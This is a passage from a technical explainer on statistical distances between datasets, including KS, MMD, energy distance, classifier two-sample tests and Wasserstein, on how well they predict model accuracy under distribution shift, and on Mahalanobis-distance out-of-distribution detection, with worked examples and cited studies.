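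Kernel density estimation replaces each data point with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) cites a standard result that the method's squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)) for n points in d dimensions. Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times in ten dimensions and 10⁷⁷ times in 1,024.

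Another option is to fit a Gaussian to each dataset, since KL between two Gaussians has a closed formula. If the two covariance matrices are equal, KL is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. This is practical, but like the Fréchet distance, it depends only on means and covariances.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

For data on a line, one can avoid densities by using the cumulative distribution functions F_P and F_Q, which give the share of each distribution at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

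KS(P, Q) = maximum over x of | F_P(x) − F_Q(x) |

Dadalto and colleagues computed this statistic on OOD scores. It never exceeds TV (*Fundamentals of Stein's method*, 2011), and it equals TV for the two bell curves because their densities cross only once.

For the earlier reference points 0, 1 and 2 and test points 1, 2 and 6, the gap between the cumulative functions is 1/3 everywhere from 0 to 6, so KS is 1/3. On a line, W₁ is the area between the two functions, which here is 6 × 1/3 = 2. If the test point at 6 moves to 600, W₁ rises to 200, but KS stays at 1/3 because it depends only on the order of the values.

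Embeddings have no natural order, so the usual approach is to compute KS separately for each coordinate. That can miss a change in how the coordinates vary together. If two coordinates each keep the same bell curve, but their correlation changes from 0.9 in the reference data to −0.9 in the new data, both KS distances are 0.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and kernel width

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works in any number of dimensions without estimating a density. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

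k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

The similarity is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points many kernel widths σ apart. MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD is also an integral probability metric, and its permitted functions must be sufficiently smooth, as measured by the kernel.

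With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. Not every kernel has this property. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

The kernel width changes the result considerably, as the MMD between the two bell curves shows.

| Kernel width σ | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 |
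|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

MMD approaches 0 when the kernel width is very small, because nearly every pair of distinct points has similarity 0, and when it is very large, because every pair has similarity close to 1. Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between points in the pooled data, which they describe as a compromise and a heuristic.

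Under this median heuristic, the width depends on the datasets. For the bell curves, it is about 1 when they coincide and about 5 when δ = 10. Comparisons of MMD values across several pairs of datasets should therefore use a single fixed width.

A large kernel width makes MMD smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make a shift harder to detect, because the chance variation in MMD shrinks too. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that the power of a Gaussian-kernel test, its probability of detecting a real difference, stops depending on the width once the width exceeds the median distance. This is plausible for a change in the mean, since with a very wide kernel MMD is roughly the distance between the means divided by the width σ. A change in shape that doesn't change the mean would be much harder to detect with such a kernel.

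### Energy distance as a case of MMD

Energy distance uses ordinary distances in place of similarities:

Energy(P, Q) = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

The energy distance requires both distributions to have finite average distances between points, and it is 0 only if the distributions are identical. For the datasets {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 6}, the average distance between a point in one and a point in the other is 20/9. The average distances within the datasets, counting each point's zero distance to itself, are 8/9 and 20/9, so the energy distance is 2 × 20/9 − 8/9 − 20/9 = 4/3.

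Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that energy distance is exactly twice the squared MMD for a particular kernel:

k(x, y) = ½ ( ‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖ )

where z is any fixed point. When this kernel goes into the formula for MMD², the terms that involve z cancel and half the energy distance remains.

This kernel has no width to choose. Huling and Mak (2022), in *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions*, use energy distance to make treated and untreated patients comparable in medical studies, partly because it needs no tuning. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that raising the distances to a power between 0 and 2 gives a family of such measures, and that some of them can detect certain differences better than energy distance does. At a power of exactly 2, the measure depends only on the difference between the means.

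### The classifier test

One can also train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure for datasets of equal size.

1. Label every reference input 0 and every new input 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled inputs and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
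4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected if the two distributions are the same.

If the two distributions are identical, the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 held-out articles varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so anything above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 held-out articles, but only 41% with 200. Holding out more articles leaves fewer for training, which can lower the classifier's accuracy.

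The best possible classifier for telling two datasets apart has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. A trained classifier can't exceed this except by chance, so twice its accuracy minus 1 estimates a lower bound on TV. The proxy A-distance, another common measure, rescales the classifier's error rate e to 2(1 − 2e). A lower error means a larger distance because the datasets are easier to separate, although Morais and colleagues write the opposite.

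A good classifier can also estimate the ratio of the two densities, which KL requires, without estimating either density. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the odds from an ideal classifier equal this ratio multiplied by a known constant.

In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from a machine learning conference across five pairs of topics. Their small neural network detected the difference in every trial. The standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair, and a faster version of MMD in 24% to 97%. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the network and the standard MMD test both detected nearly every difference.

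A classifier's high accuracy may come from a trivial difference between the datasets. If every CNN article has "CNN" in its first line, a classifier can use that word alone to separate CNN articles from BBC articles almost perfectly, whatever the articles are about.

### Saturation

For the two bell curves, the distances have the following values.

| Measure | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 | Upper limit |
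|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ and W₂ | 1 | 2 | 10 | None |
| Energy distance | 0.54 | 1.94 | 17.7 | None |
| KL | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | None |
| JS | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TV | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.9999994 | 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.999998 | 1 |
| KS | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.9999994 | 1 |
| MMD, width 1 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| Best classifier's accuracy | 69% | 84% | 99.99997% | 100% |

JS, TV, Hellinger and KS are all within a few millionths of their limits at δ = 10. Moving the curves 100 apart would barely change them, and MMD with width 1 would stay at 1.07. Saturated distances are of little use for ranking far-OOD datasets because they give every dataset nearly the same value.

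KL keeps growing here only because a bell curve has some density everywhere. If P and Q were uniform over separate intervals, KL would be infinite whether the gap between them was 0.001 or 1,000, and TV and KS would both be 1. (KS can be lower if the datasets interleave without sharing any points. For example, it is 1/2 between {0, 2} and {1, 3}.) W₁ and energy distance would still increase with the gap.

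The KL value of 50 also depends heavily on how quickly the curves' tails are assumed to thin out, because two samples of 1,000 points would almost certainly not overlap. At δ = 10, a point from P lands closer to Q's mean than to P's about three times in ten million.

Saturation has advantages too. In the recipe example, TV is 0.01 no matter how strange the recipes are. An error rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so under covariate shift a TV of 0.01 means a classifier's error rate can change by at most one percentage point. W₁ gives no such guarantee for a classifier whose predictions can change abruptly. Unlike W₁ and energy distance, TV also doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings.

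### How quickly the estimates improve

With n samples in d dimensions, the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). Gretton and colleagues prove that for MMD with a bounded kernel, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so four times as much data halves the bound. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) extends bounds for MMD to energy distance. KS also converges at n^(−1/2), but only in one dimension. A classifier's measured accuracy converges at this rate as the number of held-out inputs grows, although training a good classifier may take much more data.

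The earlier example had two samples of 1,000 articles with 1,024 coordinates, one shifted by 10 units. With a kernel width of 45, the median distance between articles, the squared MMD is about 0.029. When there is no shift, its unbiased estimate, which leaves out each point's similarity to itself, has a standard deviation of only about 0.00003, so the shift is very easy to detect. With a kernel width of 1, the similarity between two typical articles would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴ and MMD would be useless, even though its guaranteed rate is the same.

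No method is guaranteed to detect every difference with a fixed amount of data. Suppose, adapting an example from Gretton and colleagues, we collect a million articles from the BBC distribution and draw 1,000 of them at random, with replacement. There is a 61% chance that no article is drawn twice, and in that case the new dataset looks exactly like 1,000 fresh BBC articles. Yet if embeddings of BBC articles have a continuous distribution, the TV between that distribution and the stored million is 1.

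### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

A permutation test estimates how large a distance would be if both datasets came from the same distribution.

1. Compute the distance between the two datasets.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

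The shuffling is valid because, if all the inputs come independently from one distribution, every way of assigning them to the two groups is equally likely. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the test's false-alarm rate then exactly equals the chosen rate.

The W₁ between the points 0, 1, 2 and the points 1, 2, 6 is 2, but this is no evidence of a shift. There are 20 ways to split the six pooled points into two groups of three, and every split gives a W₁ of at least 2 because the point at 6 produces a large distance whichever group it is in. The permutation p-value is therefore 1.

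Permutation tests work with any of these distances, including the Wasserstein distance. The large sampling error in high dimensions also affects the distances computed on shuffled data, so it need not cause false alarms. A KS test on a single coordinate doesn't need shuffling, because the distribution of the KS distance under chance is known. For two samples of 1,000, a KS distance above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level.

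Repeating the calculation 999 times can be slow, but for MMD one can compute all the similarities once and reuse them for every shuffle. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) reduces the computation further by approximating the kernel. The median heuristic gives the same kernel width in every shuffle, because shuffling leaves the pooled data unchanged. If one instead picks the width that makes the distance largest, one must repeat that choice in every shuffle or make it on separate data.

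Related articles can make the p-value too small. If 1,000 new articles cover only 50 events, they contain less independent information than 1,000 unrelated ones, so shuffling them individually underestimates the variation due to chance. Shuffling each event's articles as a group is safer, provided that the whole group comes from one dataset.

A p-value doesn't measure distance, because it also depends on sample size. With enough data, even a harmless difference becomes significant, as with the slightly slanted sixes in MNIST. A large p-value doesn't show that two datasets are the same, since the samples may be too small to detect a difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests to establish that two distributions are close.

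| Distance | What it needs | What it does not reflect | Respects geometry? | Cost for n points | In high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Densities, with q positive wherever p is | How far mass moves | No | That of estimating the densities | Poor unless a simple model fits |
| JS, TV, Hellinger | Densities | How far mass moves; the gap after overlap ends | No | That of estimating the densities | Poor estimates; values often near the limit |
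| KS | One number per input | Everything except order | Order only | n log n | One coordinate at a time |
| MMD | A kernel and its width | Gaps far beyond the kernel width | Up to roughly the kernel width | n², or n for a noisier version | Error shrinks as n^(−1/2); width is critical |
| Energy distance | Finite average distances | No difference entirely, but some only weakly | Yes | n² | Error shrinks as n^(−1/2) |
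| Classifier test | A classifier and held-out data | Differences the classifier cannot learn; the gap after overlap ends | No | That of training | Good if the classifier suits the data |
| Wasserstein | A ground cost | No difference that the ground cost registers | Yes | n³ exactly, about n² with Sinkhorn | Sampling error shrinks very slowly |

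## Does a larger distance between datasets mean lower accuracy?

A larger distance does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, because two datasets can be far apart in ways that don't affect the model. A small distance guarantees a similar average loss only if the distance includes the labels and the model's loss changes gradually. Experiments often find that accuracy falls as distance grows, but the strength of the relation depends heavily on how the researchers represent the data.

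### The Lipschitz bound

A loss measures how badly a model does on one input, given the correct label. To compare labelled datasets, let the distance between two labelled articles be the distance between their embeddings, plus 1 if their labels differ. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of this distance.

Now take the cheapest transport plan from the reference pairs to the new pairs. When a piece of mass moves a distance d, its loss changes by at most L · d. Averaging over all the mass gives

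| average loss on new data − average loss on reference data | ≤ L · W₁(reference pairs, new pairs)

The error of an ordinary classifier has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 where the predicted label changes. Goyal and Edwards (2025), in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, avoid this jump by using a classifier that picks its label at random according to its predicted probabilities. If it gives politics a probability of 0.7, its expected error on a politics article is 0.3, and this error changes gradually as the article's embedding moves. They prove that the expected error changes by at most max(ρ, 1) · W₁ between two datasets, where ρ is the largest possible total change in the predicted probabilities per unit of distance between inputs.

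This limit is often too loose to be useful for deep networks. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) that the Lipschitz constant, the smallest valid L, becomes extremely large for such networks. If L were 100 and W₁ were 0.05, the limit on the change in error rate would be 5, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Why a distance between inputs is not enough

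Any plan for moving inputs also gives a plan for moving labelled pairs, since one can change the labels at the end of each move. The distance between the pairs therefore splits into two terms:

W₁(pairs) ≤ average distance the inputs move + average share of labels that change along the way

If we use the optimal transport plan for the inputs, the first term is the W₁ distance between inputs. We cannot compute the second term without labels for the new data.

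If the editors swap the names of politics and business, as in the earlier example, every label changes. The distance between inputs is 0, but the second term is 1, and the accuracy of a perfect classifier falls from 100% to 0%.

A small distance between inputs can also accompany a large drop in accuracy when the label definitions stay the same. If all politics articles have the embedding 0, all business articles have the embedding 0.1, and the share of politics articles falls from 90% to 10%, the W₁ between inputs is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The accuracy of a program that labels everything politics falls from 90% to 10%. The relation between embedding and label is the same in both datasets, but 80% of the mass moves from 0, where the label is politics, to 0.1, where it is business.

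This example also shows an error in Goyal and Edwards's split. Their second term compares the old and new labels at the same input, so it is 0 here. That makes their bound on the change in error 0.08, but the actual change is 0.8. A valid bound has to compare the labels at the two ends of each move.

Goyal and Edwards also quote an older bound, which uses the W₁ between inputs but adds the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the permitted kind could achieve on the two datasets. When the editors swap the category names, the extra term is 1, because a classifier that is right about an article before the swap is wrong about it afterwards. The bound then allows any error rate. The extra term also depends on the new labels, so calculating the bound still requires them.

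Conversely, a large distance doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for topic and one for article length, and the classifier uses only the first. If the new articles differ from the training articles only by a shift of 100 units along the second coordinate, W₁ is 100 and accuracy stays the same. The Lipschitz bound still holds, since it only sets a maximum on how much the loss can change.

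### Turning a Wasserstein distance into a certificate

Kumar and colleagues obtain a usable guarantee by randomising the input before the model processes it, for example by adding noise. This does not require limiting L for the network itself.

1. Choose a noise distribution, such as a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.
2. For each input x, draw one noisy version of it and let the model classify that.
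3. Measure the accuracy of this randomised model on the reference data.
4. Subtract ψ(ε), where ε is an upper limit on the W₁ between the reference data and the new data. The result is the certified accuracy, a lower limit on accuracy on the new data.

ψ(d) is an upper bound on the total variation between the noisy versions of two inputs that are d apart. If two inputs are close together, their noisy versions overlap heavily, so the model's expected accuracy on them must be similar, even if the network's output changes abruptly between them. ψ flattens out as d grows, so its average over many moves is never more than its value at the average distance moved. We therefore only need to know the average distance.

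For Gaussian noise, ψ is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose means are ε apart. If the randomised model is 90% accurate on the reference data, the certified accuracy is as follows.

| W₁ between the datasets | Amount subtracted | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 20 points | 70% |
| σ | 38 points | 52% |
| 2σ | 68 points | 22% |

More noise makes the certificate decline more slowly with distance, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the model on noisy inputs as well.

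The certificate limits only the average movement, so some inputs can change a great deal if others change little. Earlier certificates generally set the same limit for every input. The difference matters for natural changes, such as changes in lighting, that affect some photographs more than others.

However, the ground cost in this method is infinite whenever the label changes, so the certificate covers shifts in which each input may change but keeps its label. It doesn't cover the editors' swapped categories, or even a change in class proportions, because any transport plan would then have to move some mass between labels.

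Kumar and colleagues restrict the ground cost further for natural image shifts. They certify accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under changes in colour balance, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest adjustment that turns one into the other, or infinite if no such adjustment exists. A certificate for colour balance therefore covers recoloured versions of a reference photograph of a dog, but not photographs of a different dog or of the same dog from another angle.

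Within these limits, the guarantee is informative. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary model under random shifts of the same size. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a model trained with noise.

### How well distance predicts performance in experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi trained their models further on the new data, but four later studies tested models without this extra training. Several of their results are correlation coefficients, which are 1 if the loss of performance rises exactly linearly with distance and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

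Morais and colleagues had the most pairs of datasets. They divided a simulated map of radio signals on a university campus into 20 areas, trained a model on each area and tested it on all of them. One task was to compress and reconstruct the signal data, and they measured performance by reconstruction error. They computed each distance on the raw data and on four compact representations. UMAP tries to keep neighbouring points together in a few dimensions, and an autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct data. The table below gives the correlations between distance and loss of performance, and includes three of the four representations (PCA, UMAP and an autoencoder).

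| Distance | Raw data | PCA, 32 dimensions | UMAP, 2 dimensions | Autoencoder, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Between the means | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Energy distance | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Hellinger | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| MMD, linear kernel | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
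| Proxy A-distance | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Changing the representation often mattered more than changing the distance. The Wasserstein distance explained about 27% of the variation in performance when computed on raw data and 85% when computed on the autoencoder's output. On that output, the distance between the means, which is far simpler to compute, did just as well. The autoencoder had an advantage, though, because Morais and colleagues trained it on all 20 areas and for the same compression task on which the distance was supposed to predict performance.

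The figures for MMD look wrong. With a linear kernel, MMD is the distance between the two means, so the rows for these two measures should be similar, but their correlations on the autoencoder's output are 0.04 and 0.93. Morais and colleagues say they estimated histograms before computing MMD, which may explain the discrepancy. Their results are weak evidence against MMD computed directly on the data points.

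The correlations cover 400 entries, one for each combination of training and test area. Twenty of these compare an area with itself, where both the distance and the loss of performance should be about zero, which probably raises the correlations somewhat. The entries are also far from independent, since a single unusual area affects 39 of them.

In a second task, the model had to choose the best of 32 antenna beams, and the labels mattered much more. On raw data, the Wasserstein distance had a correlation of only 0.23 with the loss of accuracy. A Euclidean distance that compared the inputs separately for each beam, with a penalty for beams missing from one area, had a correlation of 0.75. With UMAP, the ordinary Wasserstein distance had a correlation of 0.76 without using the labels, so they added little.

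The Hellinger distance was nearly useless for radio signals, but it did best in a study of plankton photographs. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 29,499 images from a camera in a Swiss lake, sorted into 35 classes. They then labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days, all taken by the same camera. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on test images from the original dataset to 77% on images from the new days.

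Chen and colleagues described each image by 67 features, such as size, shape and colour. For each class, they computed the Hellinger distance between the training set and each day's images. Performance dropped more when the distance was greater. This relation was clearer for the F1 score than for accuracy. The F1 score accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned images in each class. They compared one training set with ten days, so the finding is based on ten pairs of datasets.

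The plankton study reports weaker correlations for KL and for a distance it calls Wasserstein. But its formula for that distance averages the bin-by-bin differences between two histograms without using the distance between bins, which makes it proportional to total variation. The study therefore doesn't show that the Hellinger distance predicts performance better than the actual Wasserstein distance.

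Saturation may explain why the Hellinger distance did so much better here than on radio signals. Morais and colleagues suggest that distances with an upper limit perform poorly when datasets barely overlap. The plankton images all came from one camera in one lake, so their distributions probably overlapped a lot.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether changes in the proportions of the species could explain the drop. To get the accuracy expected if only the proportions had changed, they multiplied the classifier's original hit rate for each class by that class's share on the new day and added up the results. Actual accuracy was consistently lower than this, by about as much as the whole drop, so the main cause must have been a change in how members of the same class looked.

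A class-by-class distance requires labels, so it can't be computed for unlabelled data. When Chen and colleagues computed the distance on all images together, the results were less convincing. The main text says the method worked reasonably well for the F1 score but not for accuracy, while an appendix says neither correlated well with the distance.

### When the distance leaves out what matters

Accuracy can depend on which dataset a model is trained on and which it is tested on, but a symmetric distance is the same in both directions. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the left ventricle in ultrasound images of the heart. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 if the predicted and correct outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. A network trained on the CAMUS dataset scored 0.51 on the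 EchoNet-Dynamic dataset, while a network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. Each scored about 0.93 on its own dataset.

Elyasi and colleagues compared 15 pairs drawn from six datasets. For each pair, they averaged the scores for the two directions where both were available, then compared the result with five distances, each computed on eight representations. The most informative distance varied with the representation. If the 15 pairs were independent, a correlation stronger than about 0.51, positive or negative, would be significant at the 5% level, and about two of 40 unrelated comparisons would be expected to reach that level by chance. The pairs are not independent, however, because they share datasets. Elyasi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

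A model can also be nearly as accurate on a dataset that is easy to tell apart from its training data. A linear classifier identified which of the six datasets an image came from with a score of 0.97 out of 1. Yet the network trained on the Unity dataset had a Dice score of 0.91 on the HMC-QU dataset, compared with 0.92 on Unity's own test images.

Some of the harmful differences were easy to remove. The framing of the ultrasound images differed between datasets, so Elyasi and colleagues masked the background, cropped every image to the scanned area and resized it without distortion. This raised the HMC-QU network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.30 to 0.78. A distance computed before this step would have reflected differences in framing as well as in the hearts or scanners.

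A distance can also be zero because it leaves out something the model depends on. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a program to control the traffic lights at one intersection in Utah, using traffic from 7 to 8 a.m. They represented each hour by the share of vehicles in each of eight groups of movements, such as turning left from a particular road. They compared the training hour with three other hours from the same day.

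| Hour | Distance from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 seconds |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 seconds |

The total number of vehicles also differed between these hours, so Tonguz and Taschin created artificial traffic to separate the effect of volume from that of distance. Across 91 combinations of the two, an increase of 0.02 in the distance raised travel time by 42% on average, and an extra 500 vehicles raised it by 76%. When they changed the volume but kept the shares fixed, the distance stayed at 0. Even so, a smaller percentage of vehicles got through, whether traffic was heavier or lighter than in training.

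Tonguz and Taschin propose withdrawing such a program when the distance reaches 0.04, at which point travel time roughly doubles. That threshold comes from one program trained on a single hour at one intersection. Their formula takes the largest difference in any one group's share, whereas the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance takes the largest gap between cumulative distributions. Theirs is arguably better here, because groups of traffic movements have no natural order and the usual distance would depend on how they were numbered.

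### Estimating error without labels

If a distance has tracked performance in the past, one can fit a model to predict performance on new data. Elyasi and colleagues did this using differences in image features and information about the network's training dataset. For pairs of datasets left out of the fitting, their best model explained 61% of the variation in the drop in Dice score, with an average error of 0.08. When they left out every transfer from a given training dataset, it explained only 48%. The model also explained 48% for left-out pairs when they removed the features that describe the ventricle and the frame, which can be measured only after outlining both.

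Another approach uses the model's predicted probabilities. In the plankton study, average confidence fell as the Hellinger distance rose, and accuracy was higher on days with higher confidence. Keeping only the final classifier's predictions with confidence above 0.9 left 63% of the images classified and raised precision (the share of predictions that were correct, averaged over classes) from 0.78 to 0.92.

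The simplest estimate of the error rate is one minus the average confidence. Suppose a program classifies articles as politics or business, and gives four articles probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being about politics. It labels all four politics, and the estimated error rate is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2. But if half of the training articles were about business, it is suspicious that the program found none among these four.

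Confidence optimal transport, a method from 2023, takes this into account. It transports the predicted probabilities to a set of labels with the same proportions as in the training data. The distance from an article's prediction to a label is one minus the probability that the program assigned to that label. In the example, two of the four articles must be labeled business, and the total distance is smallest if these are the ones with politics probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The total is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.6, and dividing by four gives an estimated error of 0.4. If two of the articles really are about business, the true error is 0.5.

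If the new data has the assumed proportions, this estimate never exceeds the expected error of Goyal and Edwards's randomised classifier. The correct labels are then one possible assignment, and their average cost is exactly that expected error. The estimate uses the assignment with the lowest average cost, so it can't be higher. For a program that always picks the most probable label, the estimate can be too high or too low.

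The assumption about proportions can fail. If all four articles really are about politics, perhaps because of an election, the program has made no mistakes and the estimate of 0.4 is far too high.

The result is easier to interpret than a distance between features because it is already an error rate, and it doesn't need earlier shifts for calibration. It also ignores changes that don't affect the model's predictions, such as the article length in the earlier example. However, when the editors swap the names of politics and business, the articles and the predicted probabilities stay the same. A confident classifier would still have an estimated error near 0 while getting every article wrong. Even a small random sample of newly labelled articles would reveal the problem.

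## How do the Mahalanobis and Wasserstein distances score a single input?

The Mahalanobis and Wasserstein distances can both score a single embedding. Of the two, only the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the reference data varies in each direction.

### Rescaling the axes

For an embedding z and reference data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

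If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this formula divides each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the reference embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1, so that the covariance matrix is diag(100, 1). The point A = (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean along the first coordinate, so D² is 1. The point B = (0, 5) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations away along the second coordinate, so D² is 25.

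The formula also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their values of D² are 1.05 and 20. The second point scores much higher because the coordinates usually rise and fall together. D² adds up the squared distances along the eigenvectors of Σ, each divided by the variance in that direction. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data is uncorrelated. Here the variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), and both points have a squared length of 2, so their D² values are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1.

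Unlike the Wasserstein distance, D² doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings, because the standard deviations scale by the same factor as the embeddings. Most papers on OOD detection skip the square root and call D² itself the Mahalanobis distance. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs.

### How large a typical distance is

If the reference data is Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance determines the probability density:

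log p(z) = −½ D²(z) + constant

The constant depends only on Σ and the number of dimensions d, so ranking inputs by D² is the same as ranking them from highest density to lowest.

But typical ID inputs are not close to the mean, as in the earlier bell-curve example. After rescaling, each of the d directions has a variance of 1, so D² averages d for any distribution with covariance matrix Σ. For Gaussian data, D² also stays close to d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). In 1,024 dimensions, most ID inputs therefore have a D² within about 90 of 1,024. A D² of 1,024 would be extraordinary for embeddings with 100 dimensions.

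Measured scores can be close to this prediction. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used ViT-L/16, an image model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Scores clustered around 1,000 for CIFAR-100 images and around 2,800 for CIFAR-10 images, the OOD data.

For exactly Gaussian data, a threshold of about 1,100 would accept 95% of ID inputs in 1,024 dimensions. Real embeddings are seldom close enough to Gaussian for this threshold to be reliable. It is safer to set the threshold using held-out ID inputs, because the estimates of μ and Σ fit the data they were computed from slightly too well.

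### The detector of Lee and colleagues

A classifier's embeddings usually form a separate cluster for each class, so a single mean describes them poorly. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) instead measures the distance to the closest class. Its basic detector doesn't require retraining the classifier and works as follows.

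1. Run the labelled training inputs through the classifier and collect their embeddings from the layer before the final one.
2. Compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class c.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, using the same Σ each time.
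5. Take the smallest of these distances as the OOD score, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes makes it feasible to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. In 1,024 dimensions, a covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, because the images don't vary at all in more than half of the directions. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 images for the estimate.

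Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection with softmax, the usual final step that turns a classifier's outputs into class probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that a trained classifier's embeddings might be roughly Gaussian within each class. The shared form doesn't prove this, because other distributions also lead to it.

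They also classified test images by the closest class mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This result supports using the means and the shared covariance matrix to separate the known classes, but it is weaker evidence about inputs far from every class, which matter more for OOD detection.

The Mahalanobis distance contains information that the class probabilities lack. Suppose an embedding is a single number and two equally common classes have means 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. For an input at 20, the model gives the second class a probability of almost exactly 1, because 20 is much closer to 4 than to 0. But D² to that class is (20 − 4)² = 256, so the detector flags the input.

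Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class, then measures the distance again. They found that this can separate ID and OOD images better. The second computes the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation data. The results below are for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The last column gives the share of house numbers that each method accepted when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

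| Score | AUROC | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.90 | 68% |
| ODIN, an earlier method | 0.97 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.94 | 45% |
| With changed pixels | 0.98 | 8% |
| With several layers | 0.98 | 9% |
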